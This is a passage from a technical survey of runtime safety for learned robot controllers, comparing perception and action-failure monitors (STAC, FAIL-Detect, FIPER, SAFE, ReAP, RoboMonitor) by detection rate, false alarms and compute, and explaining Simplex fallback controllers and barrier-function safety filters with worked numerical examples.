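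| Monitor | Extra memory | Extra computing per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or energy score | almost none | a few operations per class |
| Box monitor | 10 KB | 2,560 comparisons |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6.6 MB | 1.6 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbour | 164 MB | 82 million multiplications |
| Dropout sampling, five passes | almost none | four more passes |
| Ensemble of five networks | four more networks | four more passes |
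| Second network the size of DINO | 172 MB | about 200 billion operations |

The methods in the first four rows are practical on a Jetson module. Even reading 164 MB from memory takes 1.6 milliseconds on the Jetson Orin Nano Super. Extra passes take the most time and energy. If a detector takes 30 milliseconds, five passes in a row take 150 milliseconds, so the robot can process fewer than seven images a second. The four added passes use 1.8 joules per image at 15 watts, and a person walks 19 centimetres in the time they take.

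A monitor that uses a second network the size of DINO would need at least 33 milliseconds at peak speed on a 6-TOPS board like those in the safety prototype by Huang and colleagues. That would nearly double the prototype's average cycle of 35 to 40 milliseconds. Running the monitor on every fifth frame reduces the average processing time but can delay an alarm by four frames.

A microcontroller with 512 KB of memory can store the box monitor but not the full Mahalanobis matrix. It can also calculate simple image statistics. A greyscale image of 160 by 120 pixels has 19,200 pixels, so at ten clock cycles per pixel, a 160-megahertz chip needs 1.2 milliseconds to process it. If the chip draws 100 milliwatts, each check uses 0.12 millijoules. A very small drone can therefore check whether its camera image has gone dark or lost its edges, but it probably can't run a second large network.

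### Four test cases

Dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the robot moves and the scene changes. A monitor can divide the image into tiles and look for tiles that hardly change during movement. A large opaque patch should be easy to detect this way, but a small droplet that only blurs part of the image is harder. Comparing tiles over time doesn't work while both the robot and the scene are still. Ferreira and colleagues also cite conventional image processing that finds water droplets.

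Dense fog lowers contrast and removes edges across the whole image, so image statistics should reveal it, and a martingale test can detect fog that thickens slowly. It is less clear whether an alarm means that the detector is performing worse. YOLOv8 found 66.1 per cent of people in images of rain, snow and fog, slightly more than in ordinary photographs. The two sets show different scenes, so this doesn't mean that fog helps, but bad-weather images are evidently not always harder. A laser scanner may not provide an independent check, because fog also scatters its light.

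Novelty monitors are nearly useless when the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian and confidently reports an empty path. An ensemble helps only if at least one member finds the person, and tracking helps only if the detector found them earlier. A monitor trained on past failures does better but still accepts many images in which the detector missed someone. A range sensor is the best protection if the person is where it can measure them. For example, a scanner that sweeps a single plane at ankle height can miss somebody leaning out from behind a table.

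The last case is a familiar object in an unfamiliar role, such as an overturned truck, which Ferreira and colleagues class as a semantic shift. In a home, this might be a person lying on the kitchen floor. The image statistics are normal, and feature distances may or may not change. A rule that people are taller than they are wide would reject a correct detection of that person. Ferreira and colleagues write that backup sensors cannot handle semantic shifts. This seems too pessimistic for collision avoidance, since a range sensor can stop the robot before it hits a person the network hasn't recognised. But the sensor can't distinguish the person from a rolled-up carpet, so the robot may drive around somebody who needs help.

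With suitable sensors, a robot can reliably catch failures that change most of the image, such as a covered lens, a dead camera or dense fog. It can also catch solid objects that the learned model misses but a working range sensor measures directly. It will catch only some cases of light fog, small droplets and people outside the range sensor's view. It will often fail to catch errors in which the model has detected an object but misinterpreted it.

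## Monitors for learned action policies

A robot can perceive a scene correctly and still act wrongly. It may close its gripper a centimetre too early, knock a cup off the table with its wrist, or stop halfway through a job. Perception monitors can't detect these errors, so developers have built separate monitors for the policy's actions.

Actions are harder to check than image labels because there is rarely only one right action. A robot can lift a mug by the handle or the rim, so a monitor that compared its movement with a single recorded demonstration would raise an alarm at every valid alternative.

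Many failures also appear only over time. An arm that hovers above a mug for a second may be lining up its grasp, but after twenty seconds it is stuck, even though each image looks the same. Failed runs also tend to begin well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested the VLA model OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, and found that its failures began on average 40 per cent of the way through a run. Developers who label a whole run as failed therefore mislabel many normal actions.

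### Erratic movement and steady failure

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes erratic failures from failures of task progress. In an erratic failure, the policy's plans contradict each other from one call to the next. In a failure of task progress, the robot may move smoothly and consistently, or not at all, but it gets no closer to its goal. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each kind and needs no failed runs for training. He tested it on diffusion policies in simulated tasks, such as closing a box and covering an object, and on a real robot tucking in a chair.

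The detector for erratic failures, STAC, compares successive action chunks. Suppose each call returns 16 actions and the robot executes 8 of them before the next call. The last 8 actions of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one then cover the same moments. STAC uses this overlap as follows:

1. At each call, it draws many possible chunks from the policy, using different random numbers.
2. It cuts out the overlapping stretch from the old and new samples.
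3. It measures how much the two collections of samples differ.
4. It raises an alarm if the difference passes a threshold.

Step 3 uses the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity among the old samples, plus the average similarity among the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. Suppose two plans have a similarity of 1 if they use the same grip on the mug and 0 if they don't. If half the samples in both calls grip the handle and half the rim, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If all the old samples grip the handle and all the new ones the rim, it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. STAC therefore allows for several right answers but responds to a sudden switch between them.

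Checking whether a policy's plans agree cannot detect a stalled arm, because a stalled policy's plans may agree perfectly. For this case, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check camera images for progress on the task.

Such a judge is slow. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters took 2.3 seconds per judgement on a workstation GPU. A person can walk 3.7 metres in that time, and a cup that slips from a gripper 90 centimetres above the floor lands in under half a second, well before the judgement is ready. The delay does little harm when an arm stalls, because a stalled arm usually stays where it is. A faster model would shorten the delay only up to a point, since any judge needs a few seconds of video to tell a stall from a pause.

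### Scores learned from successful runs

FAIL-Detect, which Chen Xu and colleagues published in 2025, also needs no failed runs. Its main score, LogpZO, measures how unusual the policy's situation is. A small network is trained to move the features of successful runs into a bell-shaped distribution around zero. For a list of features h, the network outputs a shift v(h), and the score is the squared length of h + v(h). With two features, a familiar situation might end up at (1, −1), which gives a score of 2, and an unfamiliar one at (3, 4), which gives 25.

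FIPER, by Ralf Römer and colleagues, combines a novelty score with a measure of uncertainty about the next actions. For the novelty score, one network learns from observations in successful runs to imitate another network, whose parameters are random and fixed. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar observations, so a large difference between the two outputs indicates novelty. For the uncertainty, the computer samples several action chunks, sorts the actions for each future moment into bins, and calculates how widely they spread. The uncertainty is zero if ten samples all fall into one bin and one bit if they split evenly between two. An even split may only reflect two equally good ways to grasp a mug, which is a reason not to rely on uncertainty alone.

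Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress monitor estimates how much of the task remains, using a single learned weighted sum of π0.5's internal values. Its training label falls steadily from 1 at the start of a successful run to 0 at the end. During operation, the monitor subtracts from its estimate the share that should remain at that moment, based on the average length of successful runs, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

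This method takes longer to detect a stall in longer tasks. Suppose successful runs take 30 seconds on average and the threshold is 0.2. If an arm that was on schedule stalls, the expected remainder keeps falling by one thirtieth per second while the estimate stays the same, so the alarm comes after 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds. In a five-minute task, it would take a minute. An arm that works correctly but at half the usual speed would also trigger an alarm, 12 seconds into the 30-second task.

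Scores can rise and fall even in successful runs, so FAIL-Detect and several later monitors use a threshold that changes over the run. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested six ways to set this threshold in *ReAP*. When they set it separately for each moment, false alarms accumulated over the run, and their image monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on OpenVLA. This rose to 0.74 when they based the threshold on the largest deviation in each successful run. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't.

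The version that scored 0.74 also measured time as a share of the whole run. A working robot can only estimate that share, because it doesn't know in advance when a run will end. With time measured in steps since the start, balanced accuracy fell to 0.65.

### Detectors that learn from failures

SAFE, which Qiao Gu and colleagues published in 2025, learns from both successful and failed runs. It takes the policy's internal features as input, which the computer has already calculated. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each moment from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores over the run. Training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, keeps a small memory of earlier moments and produces a new score at each step. Both versions learn from labels for whole runs, so normal actions at the start of failed runs are labelled as failures in their training data.

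Hide-and-Seek uses the same kind of input and labels but doesn't treat every moment of a failed run as a failure. Its training has two parts. The first compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one, using the loss

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

where m is the desired gap. With m = 1 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7, and training reduces it by raising the first score or lowering the second. The second part finds the sharpest rise in the score during each failed run and pushes the average after the rise above the average before it.

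In OpenVLA's failed runs, this sharpest rise came on average 42 per cent of the way through, close to the 40 per cent that GPT-5.2 estimated from the full videos. Four researchers agreed with GPT-5.2's estimates in 91 per cent of 304 ratings. They saw each estimate marked in the video before rating it, which may have encouraged them to agree.

ReAP tries to detect a failure before the robot carries out the action that causes it. Its detector estimates the current risk from camera images. Its predictor takes the first ten actions of the policy's new chunk, forecasts the image features that will follow, and passes them to the detector's final stage to estimate the future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high. To check that the predictor uses the actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from a different run of the same task, and the predictor's balanced accuracy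 fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Ten actions cover half a second in LIBERO, which may be enough time to stop an arm that is about to knock over a bottle. Forecasts over 20 or 30 actions gave slightly worse results. The predictor learns from recorded runs, so if these contain no people, it has no basis for predicting that someone will reach into the arm's path.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses only camera images and the task instruction, so it does not need access to the policy. Its vision-language model, with about 4 billion parameters, first trains on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels, learning to predict what the cameras will show after given commands. It then trains on 52 or 100 runs in which people labelled the task phase, any failure, and completion. Failures were harder to learn than phases. With 52 labelled runs, the monitor identified the correct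 phase 93 per cent of the time, but its average precision for failures was 0.46, compared with 0.59 for a rival model trained on the same labels. With 100 runs, its average precision for failures rose to 0.72, above the rival's 0.68.

### Detection rates side by side

The table combines three sets of tests. Liu and colleagues tested the older monitors and their own on π0 in LIBERO-10, with 60 failed and 90 successful runs. They report the number of failures caught and the balanced accuracy, which can be used to calculate the false alarm rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues used π0.5 on six simulated tasks, with 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The RoboMonitor figures come from robots that packed reels and sorted tools. Robometer is a vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The version in the table was trained further on successful and failed runs.

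| Monitor | Test | Needs failed runs | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | First alarm, on average | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, from Sentinel | π0, 150 simulated runs | no | 94% | 78% | 7.6% of the run before the failure | 157 ms |
| LogpZO, from FAIL-Detect | same | no | 84% | 12% | 9.7% after | 10 ms |
| FIPER | same | no | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after | 158 ms |
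| SAFE-MLP | same | yes | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after | too short to measure |
| SAFE-LSTM | same | yes | 90% | 16% | 5.7% after | not given |
| ReAP | same | yes | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before | 10 ms (images), 14 ms (actions) |
| Progress Probes | π0.5, 600 simulated runs | no | 64% | 5% | 60% into the run | 0.03 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | same | yes | 77% | 5% | 75% into the run | 0.1 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | same | yes | 72% | 5% | 53% into the run | 0.2 ms |
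| Robometer | same | yes | 72% | 5% | 56% into the run | 550 ms |
| RoboMonitor | tools, 40 simulated runs | yes | 11 of 12 | none | not given | 180–200 ms |
| RoboMonitor | reels, 40 real runs | yes | 15 of 18 | none | not given | 180–200 ms |

Hide-and-Seek is missing because its paper does not report detection and false alarm rates separately. Its balanced accuracy on π0 in LIBERO-10 was 0.885 for tasks it had trained on. Its miss rate and false alarm rate therefore add up to 23 per cent, since their sum is always twice the gap between balanced accuracy and 1. The first alarm preceded the failure by an average of 7.8 per cent of the run's length, and each check took about a millisecond.

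Only the four monitors in the π0.5 test have the same false alarm rate. In the π0 test, each figure is an average over five thresholds meant to produce false alarms in 5 to 25 per cent of successful runs. SAFE-MLP caught more failures than ReAP in that test but also raised more than twice as many false alarms, so it is unclear which would do better at the same false alarm rate. A high detection rate means little by itself. STAC, for example, caught 94 per cent of failures mostly because it raised an alarm in nearly every run.

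First-alarm times are not comparable between tests either. The π0 times are measured from the start of the failure and exclude failures the monitor missed. The π0.5 times are measured from the start of the run, so they also depend on when the failures began.

The computing times come from three kinds of GPU, none of them edge hardware, and do not all include the same work. Liu and colleagues include the time STAC needs to sample 32 chunks, which more than triples the duration of a π0.5 call. Bhardwaj and colleagues list 0.4 milliseconds for STAC, presumably without the sampling. If sampling slowed π0.5 by the same factor on the Thor, where a call takes 405 milliseconds without it, each call would take about 1.4 seconds. FIPER has the same problem.

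ReAP's detector needs a separate image network, unlike monitors that use the policy's own features. But the smallest network that Liu and colleagues tried did as well as the large one they used in their main tests. In their real-robot tests, the detector ran on a desktop graphics card, and the predictor ran on a remote server next to the policy.

### Tests by rival teams

All of these comparisons come from teams testing their own monitors. These comparisons are more useful than results for a single method, but each team decided how to adapt and tune the competing monitors.

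Such decisions can reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with labels that rise gradually over a failed run, as in their own method, instead of SAFE's constant labels. On OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP then raised alarms much earlier, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.69. This put it well below ReAP's 0.77 in their main comparison, although it had scored slightly above ReAP with constant labels. The change was reasonable if early alarms matter most, since the original alarms came near the end of the run.

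Results for the same method also differ between papers. FIPER's novelty score, used alone on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, had a balanced accuracy of 0.72 in tests by Liu and colleagues but 0.53, barely better than guessing, in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. LogpZO scored 0.53 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 0.66 in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. The two teams used different features, data and thresholds, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also gave both methods failed runs to learn from.

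The average scores that Bhardwaj and colleagues report for their real-robot tests do not match their scores for individual tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they report averages of 0.78 for their progress monitor and 0.69 for LogpZO at separating failed moments from normal ones. But the scores they list for the six tasks average 0.72 for the progress monitor and 0.76 for LogpZO, which would put LogpZO ahead. Their simulated results are more convincing on one point because they favour a competing monitor. SAFE-MLP scored 0.93 at separating failed runs from successful ones, and their own monitor scored 0.91.

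STAC did poorly in all three comparisons. This is evidence against using STAC alone on VLA models, but not against Sentinel as a whole. The comparisons didn't include Sentinel's progress judge, and Agia developed the method for diffusion policies. OpenVLA also returns only one action per call, so its consecutive predictions don't overlap, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* had to compare successive single actions instead.

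Real-robot tests are usually small. Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a two-armed robot, with 40 runs for each of three tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. With a success rate of 75 per cent, the plate task would have about 10 failed runs, so detecting one more or one fewer of these failures would change balanced accuracy by 0.05. SAFE-MLP scored 0.89 on the same task, which is not meaningfully different from ReAP's score.

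### New tasks, policies and robots

A home robot receives instructions that its developers never tested, so its monitor should also work on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports tests of monitors trained on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and used on the other three. For OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the familiar tasks and 0.83 on the new ones, while that of a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.67 to 0.51. New tasks are a particular problem for novelty scores because unfamiliar tasks produce unfamiliar features even when the robot makes no mistakes.

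On a real arm running π0.5, the same paper tested one new task from a cube group and one from a toy-kitchen group, with 40 runs per task. Hide-and-Seek scored 0.91 on the new cube task and 0.97 on the new toy-kitchen task. SAFE-MLP scored 0.99 on the familiar cube tasks but only 0.80 on the new one.

Liu and colleagues found a larger loss. ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.68 on three new LIBERO-10 tasks, compared with 0.77 when it was trained on all ten tasks. Its miss rate and false alarm rate on the new tasks added up to 65 per cent, even though the team had set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks. The rival monitors did no better. The two papers held out different tasks and used different thresholds, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the loss depends on the choice of tasks.

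Bhardwaj and colleagues tested all 20 ways of dividing their six tasks into three familiar and three new ones. In simulation, their progress monitor's score for whole runs stayed at about 0.90 on new tasks, whereas LogpZO's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. This may be because a slow decline in the remaining work looks similar across many tasks, while what counts as "unlike the training runs" differs from task to task. On the real arm, the progress monitor scored higher on new tasks than on familiar ones, but with 20 runs per task, this may be due to chance.

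A monitor may also have to work with a policy it wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on OpenVLA's runs and used it on π0 without adjustment. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.87 when it was trained on π0. When ReAP was trained on π0 and used on OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when it was trained on OpenVLA. Monitors that use a policy's internal features, such as SAFE and Hide-and-Seek, generally have to be retrained for a different policy, because the features have different meanings.

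These tests kept the robot and its cameras the same. RoboMonitor's recordings cover two kinds of robot, but its labelled runs include all four tasks used to test it. The results therefore give little indication of how well a monitor would work on a different arm or after someone moves a camera.

### Alarms that came in time

A detection rate for whole runs includes failures detected only in the last second. In the π0.5 test, SAFE-MLP had detected 41 per cent of failures three quarters of the way through the run and 77 per cent by the end. Nearly half of its detections therefore came in the final quarter, when many may only have recorded that the task had failed. SAFE-LSTM had detected 59 per cent by the same point and 72 per cent by the end, and the progress monitor had detected 54 per cent and 64 per cent.

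On average, ReAP and Hide-and-Seek raised their first alarms slightly before the failure. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, failed runs lasted 535 steps, or about 27 seconds at 20 steps a second, so ReAP's lead was 1.2 seconds with π0 and 2.2 seconds with OpenVLA. If Hide-and-Seek's runs were equally long, its lead would be between half a second and two seconds. These are averages over the failures that each monitor caught, so some alarms may have come well after the failure. A language model estimated when each failure began.

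Lead times are informative only when the false alarm rate is low, as it was for ReAP with π0. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would have the longest possible lead time without predicting anything. Diff-DAgger, another method in the π0 test, raised its first alarm 3.2 seconds before the failure on average and missed only 1 per cent of failures, but it also raised an alarm in about 93 per cent of successful runs.

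None of these tests measured harm. In LIBERO, a run fails if an object does not reach its place, and the failure starts when a mistake can no longer be undone or the robot is clearly not correcting it. A robot can hurt someone before then, or in a run that succeeds. In ReAP's real-robot tests, the computer recorded the alarms but did not act on them.

RoboMonitor provides the most direct evidence because its alarms started prepared recovery routines. While packing reels, the real robot had 18 failures, such as a missed grasp. The monitor detected 15 of them and the robot recovered from 13, so it completed 35 of 40 runs. In simulation, the robot recovered from 11 of 12 failures, bringing the total to 24 of 30. This shows that a delay of about 0.2 seconds is short enough to repair many packing mistakes, but the robot does not have to pick up a dropped reel immediately.

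The samples are also small. Fifteen detections out of 18 are compatible with a true detection rate of 59 to 96 per cent. Eighty runs without a false recovery are compatible with a false-recovery rate of up to 3.7 per cent per run. For a robot that makes 120 attempts an hour, that would mean about four false recoveries an hour.

A monitor's score can also be used to choose actions rather than to raise an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes sampling several action chunks from π0 at each call and executing the one with the lowest failure score. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-10 from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent, but the additional samples require more computation.

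### From a detection rate to coverage

If a care robot attempted 100 tasks an hour and failed at 2 per cent of them, and one failure in 100 would hurt somebody without intervention, it would have one dangerous failure every 50 hours. In one test with OpenVLA, the monitor ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures, or 83 per cent. If the robot caught and handled the same share of its dangerous failures, one would go unhandled about every 290 hours.

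But the 75 failures were unsuccessful simulated tasks with no people present. Suppose half of the robot's dangerous failures are sudden, such as an arm swinging into a person's hand, and half develop slowly, such as a hot pan slipping in the gripper. The test provides no evidence that the monitor would catch the sudden ones, so a cautious developer counts them all as missed. If three quarters of the alarms for the slow ones come early enough, and the robot then always prevents the injury, coverage is 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.75, or 31 per cent. The robot would then fail to stop a dangerous failure about once every 72 hours.

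The monitor also raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs (28 per cent), although the developers had chosen a setting of 15 per cent. One reason is that ReAP's two parts have separate thresholds. If each part causes false alarms in 15 per cent of successful runs, together they can cause them in up to 30 per cent. At 98 successful tasks an hour, the care robot would stop unnecessarily about 27 times an hour.

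The developer could require both parts to raise an alarm before the robot reacts. In the same test, this rule caught 41 of 75 failures, with false alarms in 6 successful runs. The robot would stop unnecessarily about 8 times an hour, and on the same assumptions a dangerous failure would go undetected every 63 hours instead of every 72. To meet the PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, coverage would have to reach 99.995 per cent.

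The shares of sudden failures and timely alarms in this example are assumptions. A developer could measure them by marking the moment in each failed run when somebody would have been hurt, subtracting the robot's reaction time, and counting only the alarms that came before then.

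## Handing control to a fallback controller

Monitors for learned policies often raise the alarm late or not at all, partly because it is hard to predict whether an unfinished movement will fail. The Simplex architecture doesn't require that prediction. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new controllers on dangerous machines. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, here the learned policy, with a simpler fallback controller and a decision rule. The rule checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe, and transfers control before the fallback loses that ability.

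### The last safe moment to switch

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the robot safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, so a rule that reacts only when the robot breaks a limit reacts too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time.

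*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the set more exactly. Let β(s) be the fallback's action in state s, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of safe states such that f(s, β(s)) is in R whenever s is in R. If the fallback takes over while the robot is in R, the robot stays in R. The set depends on the fallback, so a fallback that can steer around an obstacle as well as brake has a larger set than one that can only brake.

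The learned controller therefore keeps control only if every state it could reach before the next check is safe and recoverable.

Suppose the delivery cart from earlier is driving toward a wall at its top speed v of 1.5 metres per second. The fallback controller brakes at a rate a of 2 metres per second squared, so the cart needs v²/(2a), or 0.56 metres, to stop. If the computer checks the distance every T seconds, the cart travels vT before the next check. The policy may therefore keep control only while the distance to the wall is at least vT + v²/(2a).

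| Time between checks | Distance covered before the next check | Distance at which the fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.5 cm | 0.58 m |
| 0.1 s | 15 cm | 0.71 m |
| 0.4 s | 60 cm | 1.16 m |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 2.06 m |

Checking every 0.4 seconds, about once per call to π0.5 on the Thor, doubles the switching distance compared with checking every 0.01 seconds. This is a good reason to run the check in its own fast loop.

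The rule covers every action the policy could take, including unusual ones. Suppose the cart is moving at 1 metre per second and the computer checks every half second. If the speed stayed constant, the fallback would have to take over when the cart was 0.75 metres from the wall. But if the policy can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the cart could travel 0.63 metres before the next check and then need 0.56 metres to stop, which raises the switching distance to 1.19 metres. Phan and colleagues reduce this extra caution by simulating one time step with the action the policy has proposed.

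The fallback has to take over farther from an obstacle that is moving towards the cart. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.36 metres during the 0.85 seconds that a 0.1-second check and the braking take. The fallback therefore has to take over at 2.07 metres, instead of 0.71 metres for a wall.

### Returning control to the policy

In the original Simplex design, the new controller stayed off after a switch until somebody re-enabled it, which suits a test bench better than a delivery robot. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the neural controller automatically, but under a stricter condition than it uses to remove control. This keeps the robot from switching back and forth between controllers at the boundary.

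The simulated rover drives at up to 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and checks for obstacles ten times a second. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. That distance consists of 20 centimetres for braking, 20 centimetres of clearance and 1 centimetre for gaps between the sensors. The policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away.

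While the fallback drives, the software keeps calculating what the policy would have done and retrains the policy, with a large penalty for each unrecoverable action. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained policies without the fallback, from 1,000 starting points. The original policy proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. The retrained policy proposed one in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the policy may have improved less for unfamiliar rooms.

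Retraining a policy normally invalidates earlier test hours. In a Simplex design, however, the safety proof depends on the fallback controller and the decision rule, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof when the main controller changes, as Hobbs and colleagues point out.

A minimum waiting time also prevents rapid switching, which can make a robot oscillate even when each controller would keep it steady on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a parcel robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path on a pavement. After a switch, the fallback keeps control for a set period, even if the policy's next action looks safe.

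### A checked plan in reserve

These designs need advance proof that the fallback works from every state in the recoverable set. Such a proof is easy for brakes and hard for a controller that plans a route around several moving obstacles. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace it with a check while the robot runs. For the delivery cart, with ten steps a second, each step would go as follows:

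1. The policy proposes a command, such as another tenth of a second at full speed.
2. A planner adds commands that would bring the cart to rest, here eight steps of braking, after which the brakes stay on.
3. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If the cart stays safe to the end and afterwards, this sequence replaces the stored plan.
4. The cart carries out the first command of the stored plan.

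If the new sequence fails the check, or the checker runs out of time, the cart still has the old plan in storage and begins to brake. The safety proof is that the cart starts with a safe plan and can replace it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. The proof holds even if the policy and the planner make mistakes, but it requires the checker and its model of the cart and its surroundings to be correct.

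This proof would also hold for a checker that rejected every plan. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy always stays in control if it never proposes an unrecoverable command and the planner and checker find every safe plan that exists. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks flew them directly. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

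### Correcting an action with a barrier function

A switch replaces the policy's action completely, even if a small change would be enough. Safety filters make that small change. They commonly use a barrier function h(x), which is positive while the robot is within its limits and zero at the boundary. At every step, the filter solves this optimisation for the command u:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

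The command determines how fast h changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. Each limit adds an inequality. The optimization problem usually has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, so a small processor can solve it quickly.

Let h be the gap between a gripper and a glass, and u the gripper's speed towards the glass. Then dh/dt is −u, and the inequality becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 10 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second when the gap is 10 centimetres, but only 0.2 metres per second when it is 2 centimetres. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the gap has shrunk to 5 centimetres, then slows the gripper steadily as the gap closes further.

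This works only if the motors can slow the arm as quickly as the filter requires. If the arm can decelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared, it needs 6.25 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second, so it will hit the glass. The designer has to reduce α to 4, which makes the filter intervene at 12.5 centimetres, or include the braking distance in h. A barrier function therefore also has to keep the arm inside the recoverable set.

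The check interval also matters. With α = 10 and a new command every 50 milliseconds, the gripper can close half the remaining gap in each step. With an interval of more than 100 milliseconds, it could cross the whole gap before the next correction.

### A pendulum, a rover and model racing cars

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two working systems. In each, the learned controller and the safety functions shared a chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts, kept their software separate. A crash or cyberattack on the learned side should therefore not spread to the fallback controller, although both sides depend on the same power supply.

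One system uses a neural network to balance a rod on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor combines two angles and their rates of change, written as a vector x, into a single number xᵀPx, where P is a precomputed matrix. States for which this number is below 1 lie inside an ellipsoid that approximates the recoverable set. The fallback takes over when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls to 0.1. When somebody pushed the rod hard, the network began to lose control of it and the fallback restored its balance.

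Calculating the number took less than half a microsecond. The full loop through the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, against a deadline of 4 milliseconds. The team left out the next-state prediction that the decision rule requires. They argued that their ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they observed no problems from the omission.

The other system is a rover that drives down a corridor at up to 3 metres per second. Its safety system uses only a laser scanner, not the camera. As an obstacle gets closer, the fallback limits the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stops the rover until a person restarts it. The rover stopped short of a wall from close to full speed. When somebody threw a cardboard box into its path, the safety system triggered a stop within one scan, or 100 milliseconds. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but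 they don't measure how often it fails.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) simulated one-tenth-scale racing cars. Twenty times a second, the software calculated a region containing every position the car could reach in the next second if it held its current command. If this region overlapped an obstacle or another car's predicted path, the fallback controller took over. On the car's own computer, a Jetson TX2, the calculation took about 10 milliseconds on average. In the usual configuration, it missed at most 0.03 per cent of its deadlines, or about one every three minutes.

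A neural network that steered from camera images collided in 41 of 60 one-minute runs without Simplex and in 12 of 60 with it. The team had not verified the fallback, a slow version of a controller that steers towards the widest gap. The faster version of the same controller had no collisions in 10 runs at 0.5 metres per second with two cars on the track, but it collided in all 10 runs with Simplex. The other car, driving at 0.5 metres per second, may have run into the car using Simplex, because the fallback drives at no more than 0.3. Extending the look-ahead beyond one second removed all collisions in later tests, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

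### An unconscious pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does the same job on F-16 fighter aircraft, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times, and at about the third call Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

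The aircraft was losing more than 270 metres of altitude a second, so a slightly later decision could have been fatal. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious.

The rescue shows that the principle works outside the laboratory, though one case can't establish a success rate. Avoiding the ground suits the method unusually well because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and they know precisely how an F-16 responds to its controls. A robot in a kitchen has no map of where people and glasses will be.

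### A filter for arms among moving objects

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a barrier filter on the VLA model π0.5 in a setting closer to a kitchen. The robot arm must complete a task without disturbing a nearby object, the hazard. Before each run, a vision-language model names the hazard, a detector finds it in the camera images, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. At each step, the filter corrects the policy's command using one barrier inequality per arm ellipsoid, with α = 10. Every fifth step, it follows the hazard by tracking small patches of the image.

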